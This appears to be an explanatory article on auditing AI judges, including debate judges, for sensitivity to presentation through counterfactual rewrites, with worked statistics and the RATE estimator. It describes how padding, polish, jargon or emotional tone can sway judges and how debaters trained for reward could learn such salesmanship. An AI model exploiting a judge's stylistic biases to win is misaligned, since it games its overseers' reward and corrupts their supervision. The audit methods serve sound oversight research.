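# Testing whether a debiased judge still responds to presentation: counterfactual perturbation audits

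## Why a debiased judge still has to be tested for presentation

A counterfactual perturbation audit tests a judge, human or AI, for bias. The auditor rewrites an argument in a different style, keeping its points the same, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Researchers have mostly run these audits on AI models that grade other models' answers. The audits also matter for AI debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human overseers.

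### How debate works, and where style gets in

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to know or remember anything about passports, because each debater had a reason to bring up what the other left out.

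The scheme rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and later experiments give it some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about a short story the judge had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, against 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which used AI debaters and disputed claims about COVID-19, the corresponding figures were 70.1% and 60.0%.

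Neither experiment trained a model to win, though, and debate is meant to be used in training. During training, each verdict acts as a reward, so if a judge gives a few extra wins to longer speeches, the debaters will learn to write longer speeches whichever answer they defend. Michael and colleagues make the same point about ordinary human feedback, arguing that people who can't tell true outputs from false ones train models merely to sound truthful. If both debaters used style equally well, the advantage would cancel and the only harm would be padded speeches. But nothing guarantees equal use, and a debater with weak evidence has fewer other ways to persuade the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that convincing the judge would come to mean finding subtle arguments and not "misleading salesmanship", but that won't happen if salesmanship works on the judge.

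### What a debiased judge is

The *content* of a speech is the claims, evidence and reasoning that should affect the verdict. Its *presentation* is how the speech expresses them, including its length, tone, formatting and wording. The two sometimes overlap. For example, "probably" is a choice of word and also a claim about how sure the speaker is. A *debiased judge* is one whose verdicts someone has tried to make independent of presentation. *Residual sensitivity* is the effect that presentation still has on those verdicts.

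There are three common ways to debias a judge. The first is to instruct the judge, in a prompt or a briefing, to disregard features such as length. The second is to train the judge, for example on pairs of arguments in which the better-looking one is often worse. The third is to correct the verdicts statistically without changing the judge, by estimating how much a feature such as length contributes to winning and subtracting that amount.

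Both training and statistical correction can leave a judge biased. Training may teach a judge to ignore only the styles in its training examples. A statistical correction removes only the effects of features that someone chose to measure, and it has to fit the particular judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama model favoured longer answers while a Claude model favoured shorter ones, so a correction estimated on one could increase the other's bias.

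An instruction to ignore style presumably works best when the judge notices the style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge written debates. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon or padding. Only 30% correctly named the side using it, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the device may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so some may simply have found fault with the side they had already rejected.

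### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

The obvious test of a debiased judge, measuring its accuracy on debates with known answers, can completely miss any remaining sensitivity to presentation.

Suppose that in 90 of 100 debates, the correct side also gives the more polished speech. This is plausible, since people who know a subject often write well about it. A judge that always picks the more polished speech would score 90%. It would get the other ten debates wrong, and the score wouldn't show why. Training debaters against this judge would produce more debates of the kind it gets wrong.

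Even when polish is unrelated to truth, you can't tell from overall accuracy whether a judge responds to presentation. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when both speeches are plain, and a confident tone raises a side's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If only the correct side uses that tone in half the debates and only the wrong side uses it in the other half, accuracy is 80% in the first half and 60% in the second. The average is still 70%, the same as with plain speeches.

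Something close to both problems has turned up in practice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reused a well-known set of bias tests from 2024 and noticed that its data always put the better answer first. A judge that simply liked first answers would have looked accurate, so they shuffled the order. They also varied where they put a fake citation. Their main subjects were eight AI judges that return a probability for each option instead of a written verdict. When the citation was attached to the worse answer, the typical judge's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.81. When it was attached to the better answer, accuracy fell to 0.41. The judges were marking down the citation wherever it appeared, and an auditor who had tried only the worse answer would have reported an improvement. (Some of the invented citations were implausible, and one can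 argue that a citation is content, so the distrust may have been partly sound. The trap is the same for tone or length.)

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared eight AI judges and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when two answers swapped places, though one of the stronger models still changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases. High accuracy is therefore a reason to expect less bias, but it is a poor substitute for changing the presentation and checking whether the verdict changes.

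### From job applications to AI judges

Economists studying discrimination faced this problem long before anyone used AI judges. If an employer calls back fewer Black applicants than White ones, the cause may be differences in their applications. A correspondence audit rules out that explanation because the researcher writes the applications and assigns the names. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in response to job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers, and randomly assigned each one a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

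Names were assigned to résumés at random, so good résumés were no more likely to carry one kind of name than the other, and résumé quality can't account for a systematic gap in callbacks. Employers could still have been reacting to something else that a name suggests, such as social class, but Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for this and found little evidence of it. An auditor of debates likewise has to check what else changed along with the style in every rewrite. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better résumé raised callbacks more for White-sounding names, so the name affected how much the content counted as well as affecting callbacks directly.

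In 2023 researchers began to document similar effects in AI judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) generated two similar answers to each of a set of questions, asked a model which was better, and then asked again with the order reversed. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the two answers apart. But the models were already debiased in the weak sense that the prompt had told them not to let the order of the answers influence them, and their judgments still often changed with the order.

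To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They then pasted the rephrased list in front of the original, so that the answer made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. The same judges always declared a tie when comparing two identical answers, so random variation is unlikely to explain the 91%.

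The bias then appeared in debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports difficulty telling whether changes to the debate set-up were real improvements or whether the judge just liked longer arguments. The paper describes a tournament among AI debaters instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the debaters' ratings rose with the word count.

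In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned these separate probes into a catalogue called CALM, which Lukassen and colleagues later reused. It covers twelve biases, including position, length and emotional tone, and they ran it on six AI judges. For most of the biases, each judge compared the same pair of answers twice, then once more after an alteration. A language model wrote any new text the alterations required. The repeat matters because a judge's verdict may change even when the answers stay the same. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, gave the same verdict 99% of the time when nothing had changed, and 65% of the time after a rewrite in an emotional tone.

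The biases were stronger on a dataset of everyday requests than on questions with factual answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers to the everyday requests were closer in quality, so a small bias was enough to change the verdict. If they are right, this is a concern for debate, which is meant to help with questions where the judge finds both sides plausible.

### One audit in outline

Suppose two debaters disagree about who stole a painting. One argues that the gardener had the only key to the gallery and that nobody had forced the lock. The auditor rewrites this speech in jargon, with phrases like "exclusive custodial access to the premises" and "no indicia of forced entry", and leaves the rest of the debate unchanged. The judge gives a verdict on the original debate, then on the version with jargon, with no memory of the first reading. If the judge finds the gardener guilty only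 in the version with jargon, the jargon may be the reason.

Liu and colleagues did something close to this with human judges who had not been through any debiasing. They built 68 debates around detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, they restyled the arguments and rebuttals of one side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Restyling moved verdicts towards the restyled side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study is careful, but it still runs into most of the problems an audit can have.

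The rewrite is the most delicate step because it can change the content as well as the presentation. "Exclusive custodial access to the premises" arguably claims more than "the only key to the gallery", so the judge may be responding to a stronger claim. In Liu and colleagues' study, the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, and another set contained logical fallacies, which are flaws in reasoning, not presentation. The 8.6-point figure mixes all of these. Jargon comes closest to a pure change of style. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8, so it may have had no effect.

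To choose which rewrites to use, Liu and colleagues first showed each restyled debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the restyled side and none moved away. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people are vulnerable at all, but it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary rewrite.

Keeping the opponent's speeches fixed isolates the change, but the rebuttal then answers a speech the judge never saw. An opponent responding to the edited speech might have pointed out that the jargon added nothing.

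An AI judge can read both versions without remembering the first, but it may give different verdicts even on identical text. People remember what they have read, so Liu and colleagues gave each participant a single debate and compared groups. This comparison measures the average shift in verdicts but can't identify whose verdict changed. Speaking order also mattered more than restyling. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Auditors who let order vary along with style could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

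A single changed verdict proves little, so the auditor needs many debates and a way to combine their results. If adding jargon flips ten verdicts in a debater's favor and ten against, the win rate stays the same although twenty verdicts changed. When nothing seems to change, the judge may be robust or the audit may be too small. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for any of the four kinds of restyling when they analyzed each separately, even with 369 participants.

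The last difficulty is that the auditor chose the jargon. Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetorical devices to use and did not study what debaters would learn if trained against a judge. A debater trained that way might settle on a style that no auditor had thought to try.

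## The effect being measured

In the painting example, the judge read the same speech twice, once in plain language and once in jargon. An audit repeats that comparison over many debates and averages the results. Two auditors can restyle speeches equally well and still report different averages if they start from different speeches, record the verdicts differently or restyle different sides.

### Two versions of one speech

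Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a patient as the difference between what happens with the treatment and what would have happened without it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to reward models, which score texts to provide the reward for training other models. The definition is also easy to apply to judges of debates.

Let W stand for a feature of presentation, such as polish, with W = 1 for a polished speech and W = 0 for a plain one. Each speech has two possible versions, Y(1) with polish and Y(0) without, identical in every other respect. Let R be the judge's response, say 1 if the speaker wins and 0 if not. The average effect of polish is

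E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

where E means the average over all the speeches in the audit, and the question and the opponent's speeches stay the same. A value of 0.06 means that polish raises the speaker's chance of winning by six percentage points. Normally only one of the two versions exists, so the auditor has to write the other.

This quantity, the average treatment effect (ATE), pools speeches that may respond quite differently. Some were polished from the start, and for them the effect is what they would lose if someone made them plain. Its average is the effect on the treated (ATT). For plain speeches the effect is what they would gain from polish, and its average is the effect on the untreated (ATU):

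ATT = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 0]

Suppose three quarters of the speeches in an audit are already polished and would each lose 2 points without the polish, while the remaining quarter are plain and would each gain 10 points from it. The ATE is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points, but a debater who writes plainly would gain 10 points by adding polish. If the worry is that debaters will learn to polish their speeches, the ATU, here 10 points, is the number to report. The ATT, here 2 points, is more useful to someone who plans to strip the formatting from speeches before the judge reads them.

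Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially for the same reward model. In debates, one plausible reason is that polished speeches often come from sides that would win anyway, so their polish can change few verdicts.

Auditors don't always choose between the two on purpose. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test set for reward models, compares answers in three styles. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the original answers were detailed and formatted with Markdown (headings, bullet points and the like), and a language model rewrote them in two plainer styles. Because the comparison starts from texts that already have the feature, it estimates something closer to an ATT.

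### Why comparing existing speeches misleads

Comparing the win rates of long and short speeches in past debates takes much less work than rewriting speeches, but it can overstate the effect of length. For example, long speeches might have won 65% of the time and short ones 45%, a gap of 20 points, even though the win rate rises by only 2 points when an auditor lengthens the same speeches.

Both results can be correct. Imagine that win rates depend mostly on the speaker's evidence:

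| | Short speech | Long speech |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 69% | 71% |
| Weak evidence | 39% | 41% |

If 80% of long speeches come from debaters with strong evidence, but only 20% of short ones do, long speeches win 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 41 = 65% of the time and short ones win 0.2 × 69 + 0.8 × 39 = 45%. Evidence accounts for 18 points of this 20-point gap. Debiasing the judge by subtracting all 20 points would penalize long speeches for having better evidence. Conversely, if debaters with weak evidence pad their speeches, a judge that favors length may show no gap.

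Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem by measuring how starting with a vowel, which should have no effect, changed a reward model's scores for film reviews. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The model penalised typos, so a simple comparison suggested that it also penalised starting with a vowel, and this false effect grew as they added more typos. Comparing each review with a GPT-4o rewrite that changed the first letter didn't fix the problem, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. Their estimator, which compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, stayed near zero.

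For real reward models too, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than their estimator did. One of these models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including its length bias. By the causal estimates, it had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mostly an artifact of bad comparisons. That can't be true of AI judges in general, since Zheng and colleagues found a strong length bias in two of their three judges when they padded the answers themselves. But the results from Reber and colleagues are a good reason to doubt any length bias estimated only from existing texts.

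*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is better. This improves on comparing win rates, which can make a judge look biased just because longer answers tend to be better. But the pairs in which the shorter answer is better may also be harder to judge for reasons other than length. According to the paper, longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge with a high length bias by this measure may be responding to the information rather than to length.

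### What to count as a change

With both versions of a speech in hand, the auditor still has to decide how to compare the judge's responses.

If the judge gives scores, the simplest measure is the difference between them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias as a change in the expected score after an edit that preserves the facts and the logic. Scores can reveal a shift too small to change the winner, but only if the judge uses enough of its scale. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested a Mistral model that gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, despite writing a specific rationale for each. Such a judge's scores would barely change after any rewrite, so an auditor could easily mistake it for an unbiased one.

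When a judge returns probabilities, or when the auditor is comparing win rates, the effect can be measured as a difference in percentage points or in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The choice matters when some debates are closer than others. Going from 50% to 56% adds 0.24 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 96% adds 0.98, because it more than halves the chance of losing. If polish always adds 0.24, it raises the win rate by 6 points in an even debate but by only 2 points for a side that already wins 90% of the time. Measured in points, the same judge would therefore look three times as biased if the auditor tested it on even debates instead of those lopsided ones.

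Verdicts seem easier to change when the judge is less confident. In most of the tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran on judges that return probabilities, the alterations changed 30% of the verdicts that a judge had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. For four of the biases, including position and emotional tone, there were also about a fifth of prompts on which the typical judge moved its probability by more than 0.10 but kept the same verdict. Counting changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would affect training if the developer used the probability as the reward.

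Most audits count verdicts, and there are two ways to do so. Let *a* be the number of verdicts that move to the restyled side, *b* the number that move away from it and *n* the number of debates. The flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*, the share of verdicts that change in either direction. The net verdict shift is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, the change in the restyled side's win rate. In the earlier example, jargon flipped ten verdicts each way. Over 100 debates, that is a flip rate of 20% and a net shift of zero.

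That might happen if jargon helped on technical questions and hurt on everyday ones. A debater who always used it would gain nothing, but one who learned where it works could gain up to 10 points. So a net shift of zero is reassuring only if debaters can't predict which way a verdict will flip.

Two of the judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study, Jev and Perplexity Decider, illustrate the difference. For each judge, swapping the order of the two answers changed 8 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. Jev's changes mostly favoured the answer moved to second place, raising that answer's share of verdicts by 5 or 6 points, while Perplexity Decider's changes cancelled out. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments, reports changed answers in 15.3% of cases but an average shift of only 0.17 standard deviations.

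Some judges may also declare a tie or decline to choose, in which case a single flip rate combines different kinds of change. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) separately counts verdicts that change from no choice to a side, from a side to no choice, and from one side to the other. A rewrite that makes an undecided judge pick a side is arguably more worrying than one that makes a judge withdraw its choice.

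An auditor can compute all these measures without knowing which side was right. To find out whether style makes the judge less accurate, the auditor has to count both the verdicts that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right. These changes can cancel out, as with the confident tone in the earlier example, so a judge can respond to style while its overall accuracy stays the same.

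In Liu and colleagues' experiment, too, human judges' tendency to follow the style did not track their accuracy. The odds of choosing the restyled side rose by about 19% with each extra point of self-rated confidence (95% confidence interval 0 to 42%), but accuracy did not rise.

Verdicts can be counted as right or wrong only if the correct answer stays the same however the speeches are written. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human preferences often don't meet this condition. People who preferred one answer to another were reacting to the original wording, so their preference may not hold after a rewrite.

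### Restyling one side or both

A debate has two sides, and the auditor can restyle the correct one, the wrong one or both. Suppose a judge picks the correct side in 70% of plain debates, and polish is worth 6 points to whichever side uses it. The judge's accuracy is then:

| | Wrong side plain | Wrong side polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side plain | 70% | 64% |
| Correct side polished | 76% | 70% |

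An auditor who polishes both sides finds that accuracy is still 70%, and might conclude that polish doesn't matter. (In a real audit, accuracy would probably change a little, since polish is unlikely to help both sides equally.) An auditor who polishes only the wrong side finds that accuracy falls by 6 points. Debaters would learn to polish their speeches even though the advantage cancels when both do it, because the table shows that a debater wins 6 points more often by using polish, whether or not the opponent does.

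The two-sided test is still worth running. Two copies of the same model may well write in the same style, and if that style makes errors harder to spot, accuracy will fall even though neither side gains an advantage. But the test can't measure how much a debater gains by being more polished than the opponent.

*RM-Bench* tests every combination of three styles for the better answer and three for the worse. It reports "easy" accuracy when the better answer has the richer style, "normal" accuracy when the styles match and "hard" accuracy when the worse answer has the richer style. In the polish example these would be 76%, 70% and 64%, so the gap between easy and hard is twice the effect of polish. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which tests judges that work from automatically written grading criteria, uses only part of this design. It keeps the better answer concise and lengthens the worse one or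 adds formatting to it. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety questions.

Li and colleagues tested the effects of polish and length using 2,092 questions from sources such as medical exams, law exams and school mathematics. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation and wrote a rival answer containing one planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. For the two-sided test of polish, it rewrote both answers in a more formal and authoritative tone, keeping their length within 20% of the original. For the one-sided test of length, it padded only the flawed answer, to about twice its length.

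Seven AI judges, all released in 2025 or earlier, compared the answers. Li and colleagues counted a judge as robust on a question only if it picked the correct answer in both the plain and the altered version, because a judge can be consistent by being wrong both times. They also reported how often the verdict stayed the same, whether or not it was correct, which gives the flip rates below.

| Judge | Both polished: right both times | Both polished: flip rate | Flawed answer padded: right both times | Flawed answer padded: flip rate |
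|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 4.9% | 92.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 4.7% | 85.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 2.0% | 85.3% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 4.6% | 82.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 2.9% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 9.4% | 51.0% | 41.4% |

On the 245 questions that at least one judge had got wrong, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest scores. It was right on both the plain and the changed version for 15.9% of questions when the change was polish, and 10.6% when it was padding. These figures are low partly because Li and colleagues picked questions that judges had already got wrong, and a judge that gets the plain version wrong can't be right both times.

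Both answers were polished but only one was padded, so the table can't establish that length sways judges far more than polish does, though it may. Llama-3.3-70B changed 2.9% of its verdicts after the polish and 34.0% after the padding, but it might have changed many more than 2.9% if only the flawed answer had been polished.

The percentages also depend on who wrote the texts. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions and repeated some of the tests, but not those for polish or padding. The judges' scores fell by 17.8 points on average, though their ranking stayed much the same on most of the repeated tests.

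Padding only the flawed answer also has the weakness that the fake citations exposed: a judge that marks down padding will look robust. Lukassen and colleagues tested five AI judges from 2026, padding each answer in turn. The typical judge's accuracy was 97% without padding, 98% when the worse answer was padded and 85% when the better answer was padded. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good result in the table may therefore come partly from marking down padding, especially as *Judging the Judges* found that a Claude model favoured shorter answers. That model wasn't simply choosing the shorter text, since it preferred the longer answer when it was more complete. A judge is arguably right to mark down filler, but it has still made a mistake if it prefers a flawed answer because the correct one is wordy.

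Which answer is altered matters even more for emotional tone. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Rewriting the worse answer this way hardly changed accuracy, because the judges already rejected that answer almost every time. Lukassen and colleagues advise applying each alteration to the answer where it can lower accuracy, or testing it on both answers.

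## Producing altered versions of an argument

After choosing which side to restyle, the auditor can insert fixed wording from a template, apply a mechanical rule, or ask a language model or a person to rewrite the argument. Templates and rules give the auditor close control over what changes, but they can produce only simple styles. A language model or a person can write in almost any style but usually changes more than the style.

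### Templates and rules

A template adds the same words or marks to every text. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, used templates to make answers look authoritative. One puts a line above the answer saying that its author is a PhD-qualified specialist, and another credits a university reference handbook. The answer itself stays the same letter for letter, so nobody has to check whether its meaning has drifted. (Whether a claim about the author counts as presentation is a separate question.)

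The same template can have different effects on different texts. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, showed three AI judges an answer and a copy of it with a Markdown bullet in front, and asked which was more faithful to a source passage. When the answers were one or two words long, DeepSeek chose the bulleted copy 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. For Turkish answers of 16 words or more, that rose to 81%. GLM's rate fell from about 90% to 65% as answers got longer, and Gemini almost never chose the bulleted copy at any length. The two versions always appeared in the same order, so a preference for one position may account for part of these figures. Even so, an auditor who tests bullets on one-line answers learns little about their effect in a 300-word speech.

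A rule edits the text by a fixed procedure, such as swapping two letters in some of the words. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* uses rules to add typos and informal spelling and to remove punctuation. With the same random seed, another auditor can reproduce every edit. However, the intensity setting can differ from the share of text that is changed. At a nominal 30%, removing punctuation altered 16% of tokens (roughly, words), typos and informal spelling altered 25% to 29%, and all three together altered 47%. To find out whether typos sway a judge more than missing punctuation does, the auditor should compare edits that changed similar amounts of text.

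Rules also change text without regard to its meaning. The judges in that study had to decide which of two named people a passage pointed to, and at the highest intensity the typo rule turned "Debra Reeves" into "Derba Reevea". The study assumes that the meaning stayed the same and doesn't check each text.

The auditor needs a writer to put the speech about the gardener's key into jargon or make it sound more confident, because no simple rule can do either.

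### Rewriting by people and by models

Human rewriters can see which words an argument depends on and leave them alone, but they also tend to improve what they edit. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model-written text to sound more like themselves and reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". An auditor can tell rewriters not to correct anything, but would still have to check that they complied. Paying people to rewrite thousands of speeches is also expensive.

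Language models are much cheaper. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for roughly $60. The main fault of model rewrites is that they change more than the auditor asked for. A model told to alter only one feature will often also fix typos and smooth the prose.

A model asked to revise the wording of an argument sometimes changes the argument too. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked three models to revise them. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, their use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not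 ready. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion, and dropped the "perhaps". The models also had an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about content, which may have encouraged bigger changes, but the students had the same feedback and changed less.

An auditor who asks for a version of an argument with added jargon may also get tidier sentences and a more confident claim. If the judge prefers that version, any of the three changes could be the reason.

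Narrower instructions may help. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a model first quotes the phrases in which a feature appears. A rewriting model then edits around those phrases, changing more only where the answer would otherwise stop making sense. This should make the rewriter less likely to polish the whole text, though the method still depends on it following the instructions.

### Comparing one rewrite with another

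RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues developed, accepts that the rewriter will make unwanted changes and tries to put the same ones into both versions. For a plain speech it works as follows:

1. A model rewrites the speech to be polished, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The model rewrites the result to be plain again, with the same instruction.
3. The judge scores both rewrites, and the auditor subtracts the plain one's score from the polished one's.

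If the original speech is polished, the model removes the polish and then restores it. The comparison never includes the original.

Let Re(y, 1) stand for a rewrite of speech y that makes it polished, and Re(y, 0) for one that makes it plain. R is the judge's response, as before. The estimated effect of polish for a plain speech is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)),

and for a polished speech it is

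R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

Averaging the first expression over the plain speeches estimates the ATU, averaging the second over the polished speeches estimates the ATT, and averaging over all the speeches estimates the ATE.

Suppose a judge scores speeches out of 100, polish is worth 3 points, and the rewriter always fixes typos, which is worth 5. Two speeches are full of typos, and they differ only in polish:

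| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of polish, original against first rewrite | Effect of polish, first rewrite against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 50 | 58 (polished) | 55 (plain) | 58 − 50 = 8 | 58 − 55 = 3 |
| Polished speech | 53 | 55 (plain) | 58 (polished) | 53 − 55 = −2 | 58 − 55 = 3 |

Comparing each original speech with its first rewrite makes polish appear to add 8 points to one speech and lower the other's score. Both estimates are wrong because only the originals have typos. The two rewrites of each speech are equally free of typos, so subtracting one score from the other removes the 5-point effect of typos and leaves the effect of polish.

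The two wrong answers, 8 and −2, happen to average to the correct value, 3. A single rewrite can therefore give the right ATE if the audit contains equal numbers of plain and polished speeches and the two groups have equally many typos, but it would still get the ATU wrong.

Real scores show the same kind of error. Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly sampled answers that GPT-4o had made longer or shorter. Most of the answers score between 0.08 and 0.17. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average, but between the two rewrites it scores only 0.002 higher. GPT-4o tidied one carelessly typed answer about video games while lengthening it, and the score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it again, it still scored 0.147, so most of the gain had little to do with length. Eight answers are too few to measure a length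 bias, but they show how a single rewrite can create the appearance of one.

### What RATE assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that, if two assumptions hold, RATE's estimate is correct on average and gets closer to the true effect as the number of texts grows.

One condition is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It may fix typos always or only sometimes, as long as it is equally likely to fix them when adding polish and when removing it.

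RATE also assumes that those changes have an additive effect on the score. Fixing the typos must add the same 5 points whether the speech is polished or plain. If polish affects a judge's score only in speeches without typos, RATE will estimate the effect of polish on typo-free speeches, which may be larger than its effect on the speeches the debaters wrote.

Additivity is doubtful when the auditor measures win rates, since the same polish can add 6 points in an even debate but only 2 for a side that already wins 90% of the time. If fixing a speaker's typos raises the win rate from 50% to 90%, RATE reports a 2-point effect for polish, although polish would have added 6 points to the original speech. If the judge returns probabilities, the auditor can avoid this particular problem by working in log-odds.

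The assumption about direction, in the form Reber and colleagues use for their proof, also requires that two rewrites leave the same incidental changes as one. That may not be true if the model smooths the prose a little more with each rewrite, which would give the twice-rewritten version an advantage. When the original speech is plain, the twice-rewritten version is also plain, so RATE would underestimate the effect of polish. When the original is polished, RATE would overestimate it. Again the errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are the same size, but remain in the ATU.

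### How well RATE works

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed effects whose true size they knew. In the film-review experiment described earlier, the true effect of starting with a vowel was presumably zero. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began "It was great", kept the correct spelling, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect.

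In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The request concerned only the first letter, but the rewrites also turned the girlfriend into an ex. RATE can handle this because both rewrites contain the change, but the judge is reading a slightly different story from the original.

The second experiment replaced the reward model with a classifier that estimates whether a review is positive, a judgment that should hardly depend on length. Reber and colleagues drew sets of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, while in the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. As the correlation strengthened, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect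 of length. Comparing originals with single rewrites gave results near zero, but they became more negative across the sets. This may have happened because rewriting made each review's sentiment clearer, which would have raised the scores of the shortened positive reviews and lowered those of the lengthened negative ones. RATE's estimates stayed near zero throughout.

These experiments are good evidence that RATE removes errors that are the same in both directions, but they are a weaker test of cases where the errors differ. GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it is rewriting, as the method requires, and a sentiment classifier would probably ignore most facts that a model might add while lengthening a review.

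The errors are most likely to differ when the rewrite changes length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to produce pairs of answers for testing reward models and AI judges. They illustrate length bias with a short answer saying that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, resistance training and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, so the two answers differ in advice as well as length.

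Suppose a judge gives no points for length itself but 4 points for a supporting detail. A short speech scores 50. The model lengthens it by adding a detail, which raises the score to 54, then shortens it by cutting that detail, which returns the score to 50. RATE therefore attributes 4 points to length. A long speech gives the same wrong estimate if the model first cuts a detail and then adds a new one. Collecting more speeches would only make the auditor more confident in the error, because it is the same in every pair. If the model had kept the added detail when it shortened the speech, as GPT-4o kept the corrected spelling, both rewrites would have scored 54 and RATE would have correctly estimated that length has no effect.

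This kind of error exaggerates length bias, so it can't explain why RATE found less length bias in reward models than simple comparisons did. The error could matter a lot in an audit that does find length bias.

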